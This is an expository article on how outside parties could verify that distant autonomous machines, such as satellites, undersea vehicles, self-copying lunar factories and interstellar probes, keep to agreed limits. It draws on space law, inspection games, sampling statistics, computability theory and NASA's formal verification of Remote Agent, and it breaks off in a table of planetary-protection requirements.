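# Verifying that distant autonomous machines keep to agreed limits

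## What has to be checked, and what distance takes away

Verifying a distant autonomous machine means trying to establish whether a machine that no inspector can easily reach keeps to a limit its operator has accepted. The operator is the state, company or other body that builds or runs the machine, and the verifier is the outside party that checks whether it keeps to the limit. The machine may be a satellite, a vehicle on a long undersea voyage, a robotic plant on the Moon or, one day, a probe near another star. Most of what is known about the problem comes from states checking one another's weapons since the 1960s, but those weapons were mostly on Earth, with people in charge of them from day to day.

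Definitions of verification vary somewhat. *Constant Vigilance?* (Azcárate Ortega, Cesari and Revill, 2023), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines it as the process of collecting and assessing data to inform judgements about a state's compliance with its treaty obligations. In the three phases of this process, somebody monitors the relevant activities, analysts work out what the data show, and a government or an international body judges whether the party has complied. The definition works equally well for a company that has accepted a limit in a licence or contract.

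Verification has three main goals in their account: to detect and deter violations in good time, to make cheating harder and more expensive, and to build confidence between the parties. A scheme can achieve one of these aims without fully achieving the others. One that would catch only half of all violations may still deter them if the operator cannot tell which half, and an operator who complies may welcome a check simply as a way to prove it.

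Monitoring is only the collection of data, and it needs no agreement. A state can monitor another with its own satellites, radars and other sensors, which arms control treaties call national technical means. An amateur who photographs a satellite through a telescope is also monitoring it. Monitoring becomes verification only when someone compares the data with a limit.

That last judgement is political as well as technical, and nobody expects it to rest on perfect evidence. Michael Gleason, of the Aerospace Corporation's Center for Space Policy and Strategy, notes that the United States has asked only for "effective" verification in past treaties. This means being able to detect noncompliance that might alter the country's strategic position, early enough for a response to deny the violator the benefit. A verifier can pass a machine that broke the limit (a missed violation) or accuse an operator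 who complied (a false alarm). With evidence of a given quality, a verifier who accuses more readily will miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms.

Takaya-Umehara, in *Verification Mechanism for Peaceful Uses of Outer Space*, treats the reaction to a violation as a consequence of verification rather than an integral part of it, though the paper also reports a classification that counts enforcement among verification's functions. The narrower usage, which keeps enforcement separate, seems better. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, as Gleason recounts, the United States first raised its concerns with Russia in May 2013, judged Russia to be in violation in July 2014, and withdrew five years later, in August 2019. If a machine is far from Earth, a verifier might establish beyond doubt that it has broken its limit and never have a way to stop it.

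### Five kinds of limit

Gleason sorts the limits in arms control treaties into quantitative (how many), qualitative (with what characteristics) and behavioural (when, where and how a party may use a capability). These three kinds are adequate for weapons that people build and operate, but five are more useful for machines that act on their own and might build others: limits on place, cargo, conduct, number and decisions.

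A limit on place might keep a satellite a fixed distance from other states' satellites, or keep a mining robot inside a declared site. An outsider can in principle measure a machine's position. A limit on cargo, such as the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, concerns what is inside the machine. Even a perfect record of a satellite's path would not show whether it carries a nuclear weapon.

Limits on conduct, which cover what a machine does, have an advantage in space because the same hardware often has both peaceful and hostile uses. Any satellite that can manoeuvre could in theory ram another, so a ban on everything capable of attack would cover a large share of ordinary spacecraft. During the American-Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, according to Gleason, the Soviet side wanted to count the space shuttle as a weapon because it had a robotic arm, could manoeuvre, and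 could bring objects back in its payload bay. The Americans refused. One suggestion from that period was to forbid any country's satellite from touching another country's satellite or changing its orbit. The verifier of such a rule would not have to decide what a satellite is for, but might have no evidence of a violation until the damage occurs.

The most familiar limits are on number. New START, the American-Russian treaty of 2010, allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 launchers in all. Missiles are made in factories that stay in one place, but a machine that copies itself is its own factory. The number of machines can therefore change without any shipment for an outsider to notice.

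A limit on decisions sets which choices the software may make without a human. An operator might promise that a person will approve every close approach to another satellite, or every new round of copying. Distance makes this kind of limit the most pressing. It is probably also the hardest to check by watching, because a manoeuvre can look identical whether a person approved it or a program chose it alone.

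Azcárate Ortega and colleagues argue that any verification regime for space will need clear, specific and observable obligations. The five kinds differ greatly in how well they meet that standard. An agreement that a machine shall be "safe" or "peaceful" would combine several of them, and a verifier would have to separate them before knowing what to measure.

### What distance takes away

Four machines show how the conditions differ.

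| Machine | Distance | One-way signal time | Could anyone visit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite in low orbit | Up to about 2,000 km above the ground | Under 0.02 second, with a ground station in view | Yes, with another spacecraft, but without a treaty right to do so |
| Underwater vehicle | Up to 11 km down, perhaps thousands of km from port | About 0.7 second per km, by sound | Yes, if a ship can find it |
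| Self-copying factory on the Moon | About 384,000 km | About 1.3 seconds | In principle, by treaty and with notice |
| Interstellar probe at the nearest star | About 40 trillion km | 4.2 years | No |

Distance in kilometres is a poor guide to what a verifier loses. The underwater vehicle may be the nearest of the four to people, yet it may spend weeks out of contact because radio hardly penetrates seawater. The lunar factory is hundreds of times farther away than the satellite, but a verifier could still send it a question and get an answer in under three seconds. The verifier could not, however, send an inspector there at short notice.

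Signal delay becomes a serious problem at Mars, where a message takes between 3 and 22 minutes each way, depending on the planets' positions. An operator who had to approve every step would wait up to 44 minutes for each exchange, so a working machine there must make many of its own decisions. Distance therefore makes the machine harder for a verifier to check, and it also pushes the operator to leave more decisions to the software, the part outsiders can see least.

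If a probe at the nearest star broke its limit today, the news would reach Earth in 4.2 years, and an order to stop would take another 4.2 years to reach the probe. Suppose the probe and every copy of it each build two copies a year. In the eight full years before the order arrived, one machine would have become 3^8, or 6,561. Even perfect sensors on Earth could not detect the breach in time to prevent this growth.

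Distance also takes away evidence on the ground, which is much of what states examine when they check on space activities today. Azcárate Ortega and colleagues list launch platforms, satellite operation centres, production and storage sites, trade data, patents, budgets, photographs on social media and interviews with staff. They also warn that manufacturing in space could leave satellite images of the Earth inconclusive, because the sites of interest would no longer be on its surface. A factory that made all its own parts from lunar rock would be an extreme case. After the first launch, it would order nothing, hire nobody and leave no customs records of its output.

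### The legal starting point

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the basic law for machines beyond the atmosphere. Under Article IV, states agree not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, install them on celestial bodies, or station them in space in any other way. The article also reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes and forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there, but it provides no means of checking compliance with any of these limits.

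The gap was deliberate. In September 1960 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations a ban on orbiting weapons of mass destruction, with the UN verifying every spacecraft launch in advance. Takaya-Umehara attributes the absence of such a scheme from the treaty to Soviet opposition. According to the short history in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, the United States supported the General Assembly's October 1963 resolution calling on states to keep such weapons out of space, even though it had no provision for verification, because officials estimated that American space-tracking systems could detect launches and devices in orbit. That estimate was made for the resolution, not the later treaty, and it covered detecting objects, whereas the ban is on what the objects carry.

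Article XII comes closer to a right of inspection. It opens all stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other parties, subject to reciprocity and reasonable advance notice. Azcárate Ortega and colleagues cite it while discussing the deterrent value of inspections at short notice, which is a generous reading given the notice requirement. The U.S. Department of State describes the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 as a model for the space treaty, but the negotiators left out its stronger inspection rights. In Antarctica, observers have complete freedom of access to all areas at any time, and parties may also inspect from the air. A visitor to a lunar factory would have to announce the visit and consult about it first, which would give the operator time to remove evidence of a violation. It is unclear whether a robot could serve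 as a "representative".

Article XII does not extend to satellites. No party has a treaty right to board or open a spacecraft in orbit, so the United States cannot use the treaty to inspect the Russian satellite Kosmos 2553, for instance, despite its suspicions. The treaty's other provisions for checking are weak. Parties may ask to observe the flight of a space object, may request consultations about harmful interference, and are to publish information about their activities as far as "feasible and practicable". UNIDIR's *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024) also points to Article 15 of the 1979 Moon Agreement, which few states have joined. That article combines visits with a right to consultations when one party has reason to believe that another is not fulfilling its obligations.

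The Outer Space Treaty was not written with self-copying machines in mind, and its rule on jurisdiction may not cover the copies. Under Article VIII, a state keeps jurisdiction and control over an object "launched into outer space" that it has entered on its registry, but a copy built from lunar metal was never launched. The article does mention objects "constructed on a celestial body", but only in a clause about ownership. Article VI provides a stronger basis for holding the state responsible. It makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private bodies, which they must authorise and continually supervise. A state that licensed a machine could therefore hardly disclaim responsibility for later generations of copies, though it is unclear how it would supervise them.

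The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor. According to Takaya-Umehara, its verification measures include a right to observe, consultations, and on-site inspection under certain conditions. These measures suit seabed installations better than moving vehicles. Warships on the high seas have complete immunity from the jurisdiction of other states, and lawyers disagree about whether an uncrewed vehicle can be a warship.

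### A factory that may copy itself thirteen times

Suppose that an operator lands one machine on the Moon, a factory that can build working copies of itself from local material. The operator has accepted a limit of 13 rounds of copying, with two copies per machine per round. After the first round there are three machines, the original and its two copies. Each of the three then makes two more, which gives nine. If c is the number of copies per machine per round, n the number of rounds, and every machine survives and goes on copying, the population is

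N = (1 + c)^n

With c = 2 and n = 13, this comes to 3^13 = 1,594,323 machines. The total depends heavily on the assumption of survival. If each machine stopped working permanently after making its two copies, only 2^13 = 8,192 would be working after the thirteenth round.

A count of more than 1.59 million machines would prove a violation, provided that the operator landed only one machine at the start. A lower count would not prove compliance, because machine failures can offset the growth from extra rounds. Suppose that a fifth of all machines fail at the end of each round. The population then grows by a factor of 2.4 per round, and the 13 permitted rounds leave about 88,000 machines. An operator who cheated and ran 16 rounds would have about 1.2 million, which is still below 1.59 million. To catch the three extra rounds, the verifier would need to know the failure rate, or the age and parentage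 of the machines, as well as how many there are.

The formula also makes timing awkward, because two thirds of the permitted machines, 1,062,882, appear in the last round, so for most of its history the project looks small next to its final size. A fourteenth round would bring the total to about 4.78 million. The limit also has to hold for every machine separately. If a single machine and its descendants kept copying after the thirteenth round, they would produce another 1.59 million in 13 more rounds. Even a careful inspection of a sample could easily miss that machine. The last of the 16 principles of verification that the UN Disarmament Commission drew up in 1988, which UNIDIR reprints, is that a regime must cover all relevant weapons, facilities, locations and activities, but here the list of relevant facilities would grow as the machines copied themselves.

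No such factory exists, and no treaty limits one. The numbers 13 and two are illustrative. The idea has a long history on paper, from John von Neumann's mathematical model of self-replication, which Arthur Burks published in 1966 after von Neumann's death, to present engineering proposals. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, argues that such machines could industrialise the Moon with local resources. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* describes the proposed safeguard, a cap on replication cycles modelled on biology. A built-in replication counter would apply the cap by counting down with each round and stopping the copying at zero. The hardware is much less developed than the proposals. In 2019 Ellery and a co-author reported in *To evolve or not to evolve* that most of their effort to date had gone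 into 3D printing. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, is among those who doubt that such machines can work at all.

The evidence therefore has to come from other cases, and each matches only part of this one. Satellites are machines out of human reach that states already watch, but they do not multiply. Nuclear safeguards offer the longest experience of verifying a count. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses declared inventories, seals, sensors and inspections to check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use, but this system depends on inspectors who can go back and look. Autonomous weapons raise the question of which decisions software may take without a person, though armies can at least bring these machines home and examine them. The lunar factory would combine the difficulties of all three.

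## What theory says can be known from outside

Some limits on what a verifier can know come from probability, game theory and the mathematics of computation, rather than from shortcomings in telescopes or treaties. They apply to an undersea vehicle as much as to a probe near another star. Most can be avoided, but usually only by accepting some other disadvantage.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a verifier tests 100,000 machines, of which 1 in 1,000 breaks its limit. The test catches 99% of violators and wrongly flags only 1% of compliant machines. The verifier will flag 99 of the 100 violators, but also 999 of the 99,900 compliant machines, so only about 9% of its 1,098 alarms will be correct.

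In general, if a share p of the machines violates, and the test flags a share s of violators and a share f of compliant machines, the share of alarms that are true is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

When violations are rare, the false-alarm rate f matters far more than the detection rate s. Catching every violator instead of 99% would leave the share of alarms that are correct at about 9%, whereas cutting f from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. A pass is much better evidence than an alarm here, because only one of the 98,902 machines that pass is a violator.

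*Verification*, from a 1985 book by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that designers can leave analysts to filter out false alarms instead of making the sensors less sensitive. The later this filtering happens, the more time and skill it takes.

A second test can filter out false alarms. If it is as good as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, applying it to the 1,098 flagged machines leaves about 98 violators and 10 compliant machines, so about 91% of the remaining alarms are true. However, two violators escape instead of one. Independence is also a strong assumption, because whatever made a compliant machine look suspicious to one telescope may well do the same to another. The verifier can also ask the operator for an explanation, which SIPRI considers an excellent method that states use too rarely. This would be less useful for a probe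 whose own operator had to wait years for an answer.

SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a later chapter of the same book, expects "possible violations" to far outnumber real ones, and argues that a party should be presumed innocent until proven guilty. The 9% figure supports this view. But proving a violation takes time, and a verifier may have little time if the machines can copy themselves.

### How many machines to examine

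A verifier who cannot test every machine has to take a sample. If 1% of a large population violates, a machine picked at random complies with probability 0.99, and n machines picked at random all comply with probability 0.99^n. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one violator, the verifier needs 0.99^n to be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

This means examining 299 machines. The size of the population makes little difference. With only 1,000 machines, ten of them violators, the verifier would still need to examine 258. The sample grows much larger when violators are rarer, rising to 2,995 if 0.1% of a large population violates. If only one of the lunar factory's 1,594,323 permitted machines is a violator, a 95% chance of finding it requires examining 95% of them, or about 1.51 million.

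This calculation assumes that the verifier recognises violators without error. If each examination instead has the 1% false-alarm rate given above, and all 299 machines in the sample comply, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.99^299, or about 95%. This is the same as the chance of finding a violator in a sample of that size when 1% of the population violate the limits, so a single alarm is very weak evidence of a violation until someone has followed it up.

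The sample must also be random, and the verifier must draw it. That requires a complete list of the machines. If the machines build new machines, the operator might be the only source of that list, and any machine missing from it could never be selected.

SIPRI discusses a sampling model in which missiles move among a much larger number of silos and the other side may inspect some of the silos. The model's author treats one extra missile as politically troubling but militarily unimportant, and sets the sample to catch only militarily significant cheating. That is reasonable for missiles but not for machines that copy themselves, because the descendants of a single violator could eventually match the entire permitted population. SIPRI's working hypothesis is that more significant violations are harder to keep secret. This probably holds for self-copying machines too, but by the time a violation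 is conspicuous, the best time to stop it has passed.

### The inspection game

Operators choose whether to cheat, partly based on what they expect the verifier to do. Inspection games model this choice, whereas the calculations so far treat violators as a fixed share of the population. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), Dresher introduced these games in 1962 and Kuhn in 1963, with the monitoring of Cold War arms agreements in mind.

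*A quantum extension to inspection game* (2015) sets out a simple inspection game between an employer and a worker, which can also describe a licensing body and an operator. Suppose the body pays the operator 10 units a year to keep to a limit. Compliance is worth 20 to the body and costs the operator 2. An inspection costs the body 1 and reveals any violation, and an operator found in violation loses the payment.

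| | Operator complies | Operator violates |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier inspects | Verifier 9, operator 8 | Verifier −1, operator 0 |
| Verifier does not inspect | Verifier 10, operator 8 | Verifier −10, operator 10 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the verifier never inspects, the operator violates, which makes inspection worthwhile. If the verifier always inspects, the operator complies, which makes inspection a waste of money. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, both sides choose at random.

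Each side's probability is the one that leaves the other indifferent between its two choices. If the verifier inspects with probability p, the operator earns 10(1 − p) on average by violating and 8 by complying, which are equal at p = 0.2. The verifier is indifferent when the operator violates with probability 0.1, because an inspection costs 1 and saves a payment of 10 one time in ten. So the verifier inspects in 20% of years, and the operator violates in 10%.

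The operator's rate of cheating therefore equals the verifier's cost per inspection divided by the payment at stake. Inspections at a distance are expensive, so the operator would cheat more often. If an inspection cost 5 instead of 1, the operator would cheat half the time. If it cost more than 10, the verifier would never inspect and the operator would always cheat.

The verifier can do better by announcing the odds in advance. Suppose it commits to inspecting with probability 0.21, and the operator believes it. Violating now earns the operator 7.9 on average, compared with 8 for complying, so the operator complies every time. The verifier's average return rises from 8 to 9.79, even though it inspects barely more often. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal as a scheme that induces a strategic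 opponent to behave legally, and inspector leadership comes close to it. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) gives the general condition that the operator must expect to gain less from violating than from complying. The commitment has to be credible, though, because once the operator complies, the verifier is tempted to skip the inspections and save the money.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a verifier who has fewer inspections than periods to cover, and an operator who can count the visits and so cheat without risk after the last one. With one inspection, ten periods, one intended violation, and a penalty equal to the reward for an undetected violation, the verifier in von Stengel's solution inspects in the first period with probability 1/11. If the inspection is still unused, the probability rises to 1/10 in the second period, 1/9 in the third, and so on.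 A violation in any of the first nine periods therefore has a 1/11 chance, or about 9%, of being caught.

An inspection mission to the Moon would fit this model well, since the operator would see it coming and know that another was unlikely soon. The verifier is better off if the operator cannot tell when a check takes place. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes on-site inspections, which the operator can observe, from remote surveillance, which the operator may not notice.

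The games assume an operator who will cheat if cheating is advantageous. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on choosing inspection strategies, acknowledges that in practice inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases, and that both sides want to avoid false alarms. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, models a verifier who can only assign probabilities to whether the partner is a violator, a complier or a "deterrable", who complies only under threat of detection. The model yields a rule for setting the detection threshold and conditions under which it is best not to verify at all.

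The error-rate example shows how the second result could arise. That test produced about ten false alarms for every true one. If the verifier acted on every alarm, and a false accusation did more than a tenth as much harm as a true one did good, the test would do more harm than good overall unless it also deterred violations. Deterrence would make a smaller share of the alarms true. If the test deterred nine violators in ten, the share of machines in violation would fall to 1 in 10,000, and the share of alarms that are true would fall from 9% to about 1%. This may partly explain the claim in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) that one scheme can give more ambiguous evidence than another and still be better at deterring violations.

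### Why no checker works on every program

A limit on decisions applies to software. Even if a verifier has the full text of a machine's program, no checker can determine in every case whether the machine will keep to its limit. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others do not. No procedure can always determine correctly, in finite time, whether an arbitrary program has such a property.

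The argument starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a checker H could always answer it correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text, and does the opposite. When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "loops forever". H is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

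Suppose a different checker, C, could always determine whether a factory's control program will ever order a fourteenth round of copying. For any program P, we can write a control program that first runs P in a sealed part of its memory, with no connection to the machinery, and then orders a fourteenth round. This control program breaks the limit if and only if P stops. C would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for other limits on behaviour.

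Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, apply this kind of reasoning to weapons, but argue directly from the halting problem rather than from Rice's theorem. In their central thought experiment, an engineer with a criminal past supplies the software for a railway switch, including its source code. A robot must detain her if the code would ever send a train towards workers on the track, and must otherwise let her go. A right answer exists and the robot has all the information, but no algorithm can find that answer in every case. In the military version, drones land on suspicious convoys of self-driving vehicles and examine the autopilot software. They are to use deadly force only if the software is malicious.

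Englert and colleagues show that banning programs that could run forever would not solve the problem. Even if a program always finishes in a time proportional to the length of its input, no algorithm can always tell whether some input will make it carry out a particular instruction. Their proof uses a program that simulates another program for as many steps as its input is long, and reaches the instruction only if the simulated program finishes within those steps. Some input therefore triggers the instruction if and only if the simulated program eventually stops.

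Running the program or watching the machine can reveal a violation but may not rule out a later one. If the program is going to violate the limit on a known input, a verifier who simulates it for long enough will see the violation. If it never will, the simulation may continue indefinitely, and the verifier can never be sure that a violation is not still to come. Some computer viruses, for example, activate on a set date, and a hostile designer could set such a date for after the machine's arrival.

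The theorem concerns the worst case, and Englert and colleagues admit that the hard cases may be rare and artificial, but a hostile operator could write one on purpose. Real computers also have finite memory, so a checker could in principle work through every state the machine can be in, but even one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states.

A verifier does not have to accept arbitrary programs. Englert and colleagues recommend that regulators require the producer to supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Such a proof may be very hard to find, but checking it is routine because each line must follow from earlier lines by fixed rules. The verifier rejects any program without a valid proof. This will exclude some harmless programs, which their designers must then rewrite in a form that is easier to prove correct.

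The core of such a proof could be short, as in the case of a replication counter that starts at 13. The program can order a round of copying at only one point in its code, and only when the counter is above zero. Each order reduces the counter by one, so the number of rounds ordered plus the counter's value always equals 13. Since the counter never goes below zero, the program never orders more than 13 rounds. The same limit holds along every line of descent if each copy starts with its parent's reduced count.

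This argument holds however complicated the rest of the software is, as long as the rest can't change the counter or order copying by another route. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a similar division for inspections. He would open only the subsystems that carry out the critical function, which he calls verification zones. Inspectors would trace where these subsystems get their instructions, and would assume that AI controls any instruction coming from a closed part of the machine. Many experts have thought that inspectors need access to all of a machine's software, since any unread part might hide a program that controls a forbidden function. But states are unlikely to grant full access, and even its makers may not understand software produced by machine learning.

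For the lunar factory, the verification zone would contain the counter and the circuit that starts a round of copying. This approach works well for a numerical limit but much less well for a rule such as "never endanger another satellite", because someone would first have to define danger precisely. In every case, the proof covers only the program as written and does not establish that a distant machine still runs it or that the hardware executes it correctly.

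### Detection in time

The American demand for "effective" verification is largely about time. Mittelsteadt quotes the version by Paul Nitze, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, under which the United States should be able to detect a militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". A late discovery is therefore good enough if a response still works.

The response time for a distant machine is the sum of the time until someone notices the violation, the time the verifier takes to decide, and the time the signals spend travelling. At the nearest star, 4.24 light years away, the evidence and the reply together spend 8.48 years travelling. An order to stop a forbidden round of copying would therefore take effect at least that long after the copying began, even if an observer on the spot reported it immediately and the verifier decided at once.

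In that time, the line of a probe that completes one round of copying a year would grow 6,561-fold. If a round takes ten years, however, the order arrives before the first forbidden copies are complete, so at this distance only the slower machine meets Nitze's standard. The outcome depends on the ratio of the round-trip time to the copying time. If the ratio is below one, the verifier can in principle stop the first forbidden round. If it is above one, the line grows exponentially with the ratio. Even the slower machine would fail the standard at Tau Ceti, about 12 light years away, because it would complete two rounds and its line would grow ninefold before an order could reach it.

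Real cases would be worse, because someone has to notice the violation first. Avenhaus and Krieger describe a contest in which the verifier tries to shorten the time between the start of a violation and its detection, and the operator tries to lengthen it. If the observer near the star checked the fast machine only once every two years, a violation just after a check would gain two more rounds, and the line would grow 59,049-fold.

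Decisions are also slow. Gleason quotes a US State Department warning that it may take significant time to establish whether suspicious activities are violations or merely a different way of implementing a treaty. In the dispute over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States withdrew a little over six years after its first complaint. If a verifier took that long over a lunar factory that went through one round of copying a year, the factory would complete six forbidden rounds and grow 729-fold. Signals reach the Moon quickly, so the delay that matters there is political. The advice to presume innocence and follow up every alarm is sound when most alarms are false, but following it takes time, during which a fast-copying machine would multiply.

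Deterrence may still work where a timely response is impossible. An operator on Earth can be fined or lose its licence as soon as evidence of a violation arrives, which takes 4.24 years from the nearest star. A command sent in response would take another 4.24 years to reach the probe. An operator who expects the penalty and cares about it may never violate the limits. But the threat works only on someone who chooses to violate. Avenhaus and Krieger exclude random failures from inspection games because they involve no adversary acting strategically. If a probe kept copying itself because of a fault, punishing its operator would not stop it.

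## Evidence gathered before launch

The best time to find a fault in a distant machine is before launch, when people can open the machine, weigh and X-ray it, read its software, swab its surfaces, and check again if a result is unclear. But their findings only cover the machine as it was on the day they examined it, and the limit applies for years afterwards. The verifier therefore also needs reason to believe that the machine and software that flew were the ones inspected.

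### Inspecting the payload at the launch site

Inspection before launch is most clearly justified for limits on cargo. Harrison's *Space and Verification* reports that, during the Senate hearings on the Outer Space Treaty, officials acknowledged that American sensors could not verify the purpose or content of any particular object in space, but argued that the sensors could still detect a mass deployment before it became militarily significant. That standard may have been good enough for orbiting weapons but, like the sampling of missiles, it would be too loose for machines that copy themselves.

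In 1987 the Soviet Union asked the 40-nation disarmament conference in Geneva to consider on-site inspection of everything that states meant to station in space. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Propose Monitors for All Space Launches* that Western delegates thought the proposal was aimed largely at the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American research programme on missile defence in space. The Soviet Union set out the details a year later in *Establishment of an International System of Verification of the Non-Deployment of Weapons* (1988).

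Under this plan, an International Space Inspectorate would keep permanent teams at every launch site. Before each launch, the host state would tell the inspectorate the date and place, the type of rocket, the planned orbit and general facts about the object to be launched. The team would start inspecting some days before technicians mounted the object on the rocket, and the host would admit it to the mounting area and the launch pad. Inspectors could also visit agreed stores, factories, laboratories and test centres. A state that suspected an undeclared launch could ask for an explanation, which the inspectorate would request within 24 hours. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the state could ask for an inspection of the launch site and of the area where parts of the rocket had come down.

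The Soviet Union called inspection directly before launch the simplest and most effective method, but its paper leaves the hardest matters open. It leaves blank the number of inspectors and the days of notice, and it defers the list of banned devices to later negotiation. The host state would also have kept considerable control. The permanent team would have included the host's representatives, and the host would have had the right to approve the other members and to check and approve their instruments. States never adopted the scheme.

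According to Azcárate Ortega and colleagues, inspectors could already check whether a payload carries a nuclear weapon and measure a rocket to estimate how much it can lift. They could also examine a vehicle from the outside and use sensors to image its contents, as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed. More ambitiously, they could follow a spacecraft from the factory through assembly and testing to launch. Companies would probably resist to protect their trade secrets, and costs would rise quickly with the number of sites, so Azcárate Ortega and colleagues treat on-site work as a last step. They also note that inspectors under the old missile treaties could not search declared sites freely for banned items.

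Inspectors at the launch site could establish how many machines the lunar factory starts with, which might be impossible to work out later. The permitted total of 1,594,323 is based on one starting machine. A second machine hidden in the same payload would double the population at every stage, to 3,188,646 after the thirteenth round, without any machine exceeding its own limit. Inspectors could also count any chips or other parts that the factory carries because it cannot make them. They would learn much less about what the factory will do later, because the equipment that builds the permitted thirteenth round could also build a fourteenth, and whether it does depends mostly on the software.

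### Reviewing and proving the software

Engineers usually examine software by running it many times and looking for failures. Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a program, or a simplified model of it, cannot break a stated rule. By Rice's theorem, no method can do this for every program, but a computer can often search a small enough model completely. In model checking, an engineer writes such a model and states the rule in logic. The checker then explores every state the model can reach, and if one breaks the rule, it prints the steps that led there.

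This is especially useful for programs that do several things at once. Suppose two tasks of 20 steps each share a computer, which may switch between them after any step. The number of possible orders is

40! / (20! × 20!) = 137,846,528,820

Tests cover only the orders in which the two tasks' steps happen to run. A model checker can cover all 138 billion possible orders because many of them lead to the same state. Each task has only 21 possible positions, counting the start and the finish, so the pair has 21 × 21 = 441 combinations of positions. The checker has to examine each of these once for every combination of values the tasks' data can take.

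NASA's Remote Agent shows what this method can find and miss. It was an autonomous controller that flew on the probe Deep Space 1, launched in October 1998. Its planner worked out how to reach the mission's goals, its executive issued the commands, and a third component diagnosed failures and suggested repairs. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes two examinations of the executive, one in 1997 and the other just after the software failed in space.

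In 1997 a team at NASA's Ames Research Center modelled the core of the executive, reducing about 3,000 lines of code to 500. The model covered a table in which each task "locks" the conditions it depends on, such as a camera being switched on, so that other tasks do not undo them. When something changes, a monitoring task wakes and compares the table with the spacecraft's actual state. The team checked that every task releases its locks before it ends, and that the program stops any task whose locked condition has failed. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks over six weeks, and checking it took about one week, with each run of the checker lasting 20 seconds at most. The team found five errors, of which four broke one of these two rules and one was a minor inefficiency.

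One of the errors was in how the monitoring task went to sleep. The task first checked a counter to see whether anything had changed, and if nothing had, it slept until the next signal. If a change came between the check and the sleep, the task missed the signal and slept anyway. The team suggested making the check and the sleep a single step that no other task could interrupt.

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. According to SpaceDaily, about 20 hours later it failed to shut down the ion engine when expected. Its executive had stopped issuing commands, though the spacecraft was healthy. Controllers gathered data and then sent a command to end the experiment. By then the software had met 70% of its objectives, and it met the rest in a second run that Friday.

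The cause was the same mistake in a different part of the code. One task checked for a signal and found none. The signal arrived just before the task began to wait, so the task missed it. The sender was waiting for a reply, so each task waited for the other indefinitely, a condition called deadlock. This stopped the executive altogether, whereas the error the team found in 1997 could have left a fault on the spacecraft unnoticed.

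Havelund and colleagues then tested whether model checking could have found the fault before the flight. They received the code on a Friday, without being told where the error was. One group read it and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group modeled those lines, and by Sunday the checker had reported the deadlock. The exercise was not entirely blind, because members of both groups had noticed the resemblance to the error from 1997.

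Ordinary testing had missed the fault. The developers had fixed between 100 and 200 bugs over 18 months and had run the complete system for more than 300 hours. A member of the team told the journalist John McHale that the program had run about 3,000 times on Earth without showing this bug. If the fault occurred in 1 run in 1,000, 3,000 independent runs would have had a 95% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.999^3,000). But this calculation holds only if conditions in flight match those on the ground, and the testers had not anticipated the conditions that set off the deadlock.

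The 1997 work did not prevent the failure because it covered only part of the executive, and programmers wrote the faulty code after it ended. The work was also a trial of the method, while Remote Agent's formal qualification relied on conventional tests. In 1999, a certificate that experts had model-checked the executive would have been partly true but quite misleading. Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified model may have left out errors even in the part of the code they examined. A proof about a replication counter could fail in a similar way if a programmer later added a second route to the copying machinery.

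A graduate student and a professor at the University of Oregon worked with a researcher at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory to formally verify the fault protection system of NASA's Deep Impact probe, which struck the comet Tempel 1 in July 2005. The student, Razermera Mamy, writes in *UO Research Protects Space Vessel* (2005) that the $330 million mission could not proceed until they had done so.

### Counting microbes

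For planetary protection, space agencies already check some spacecraft against a numerical limit before launch, to keep Earth microbes from contaminating other worlds and confusing the search for life there. Microbes are fairly similar to self-copying machines in this respect, since they can also multiply where nobody can reach them.

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes the main guidelines. They are not law, but agencies such as NASA apply similar rules to their own missions. The requirements depend on where a spacecraft is going and what it will do there.

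| Mission | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Moon lander | Documentation and, depending on the site, a list of organic materials, but no microbial count |
| Mars lander that does not look for life | At most 300,000 bacterial spores on exposed surfaces, averaging no more than 300 per square metre |
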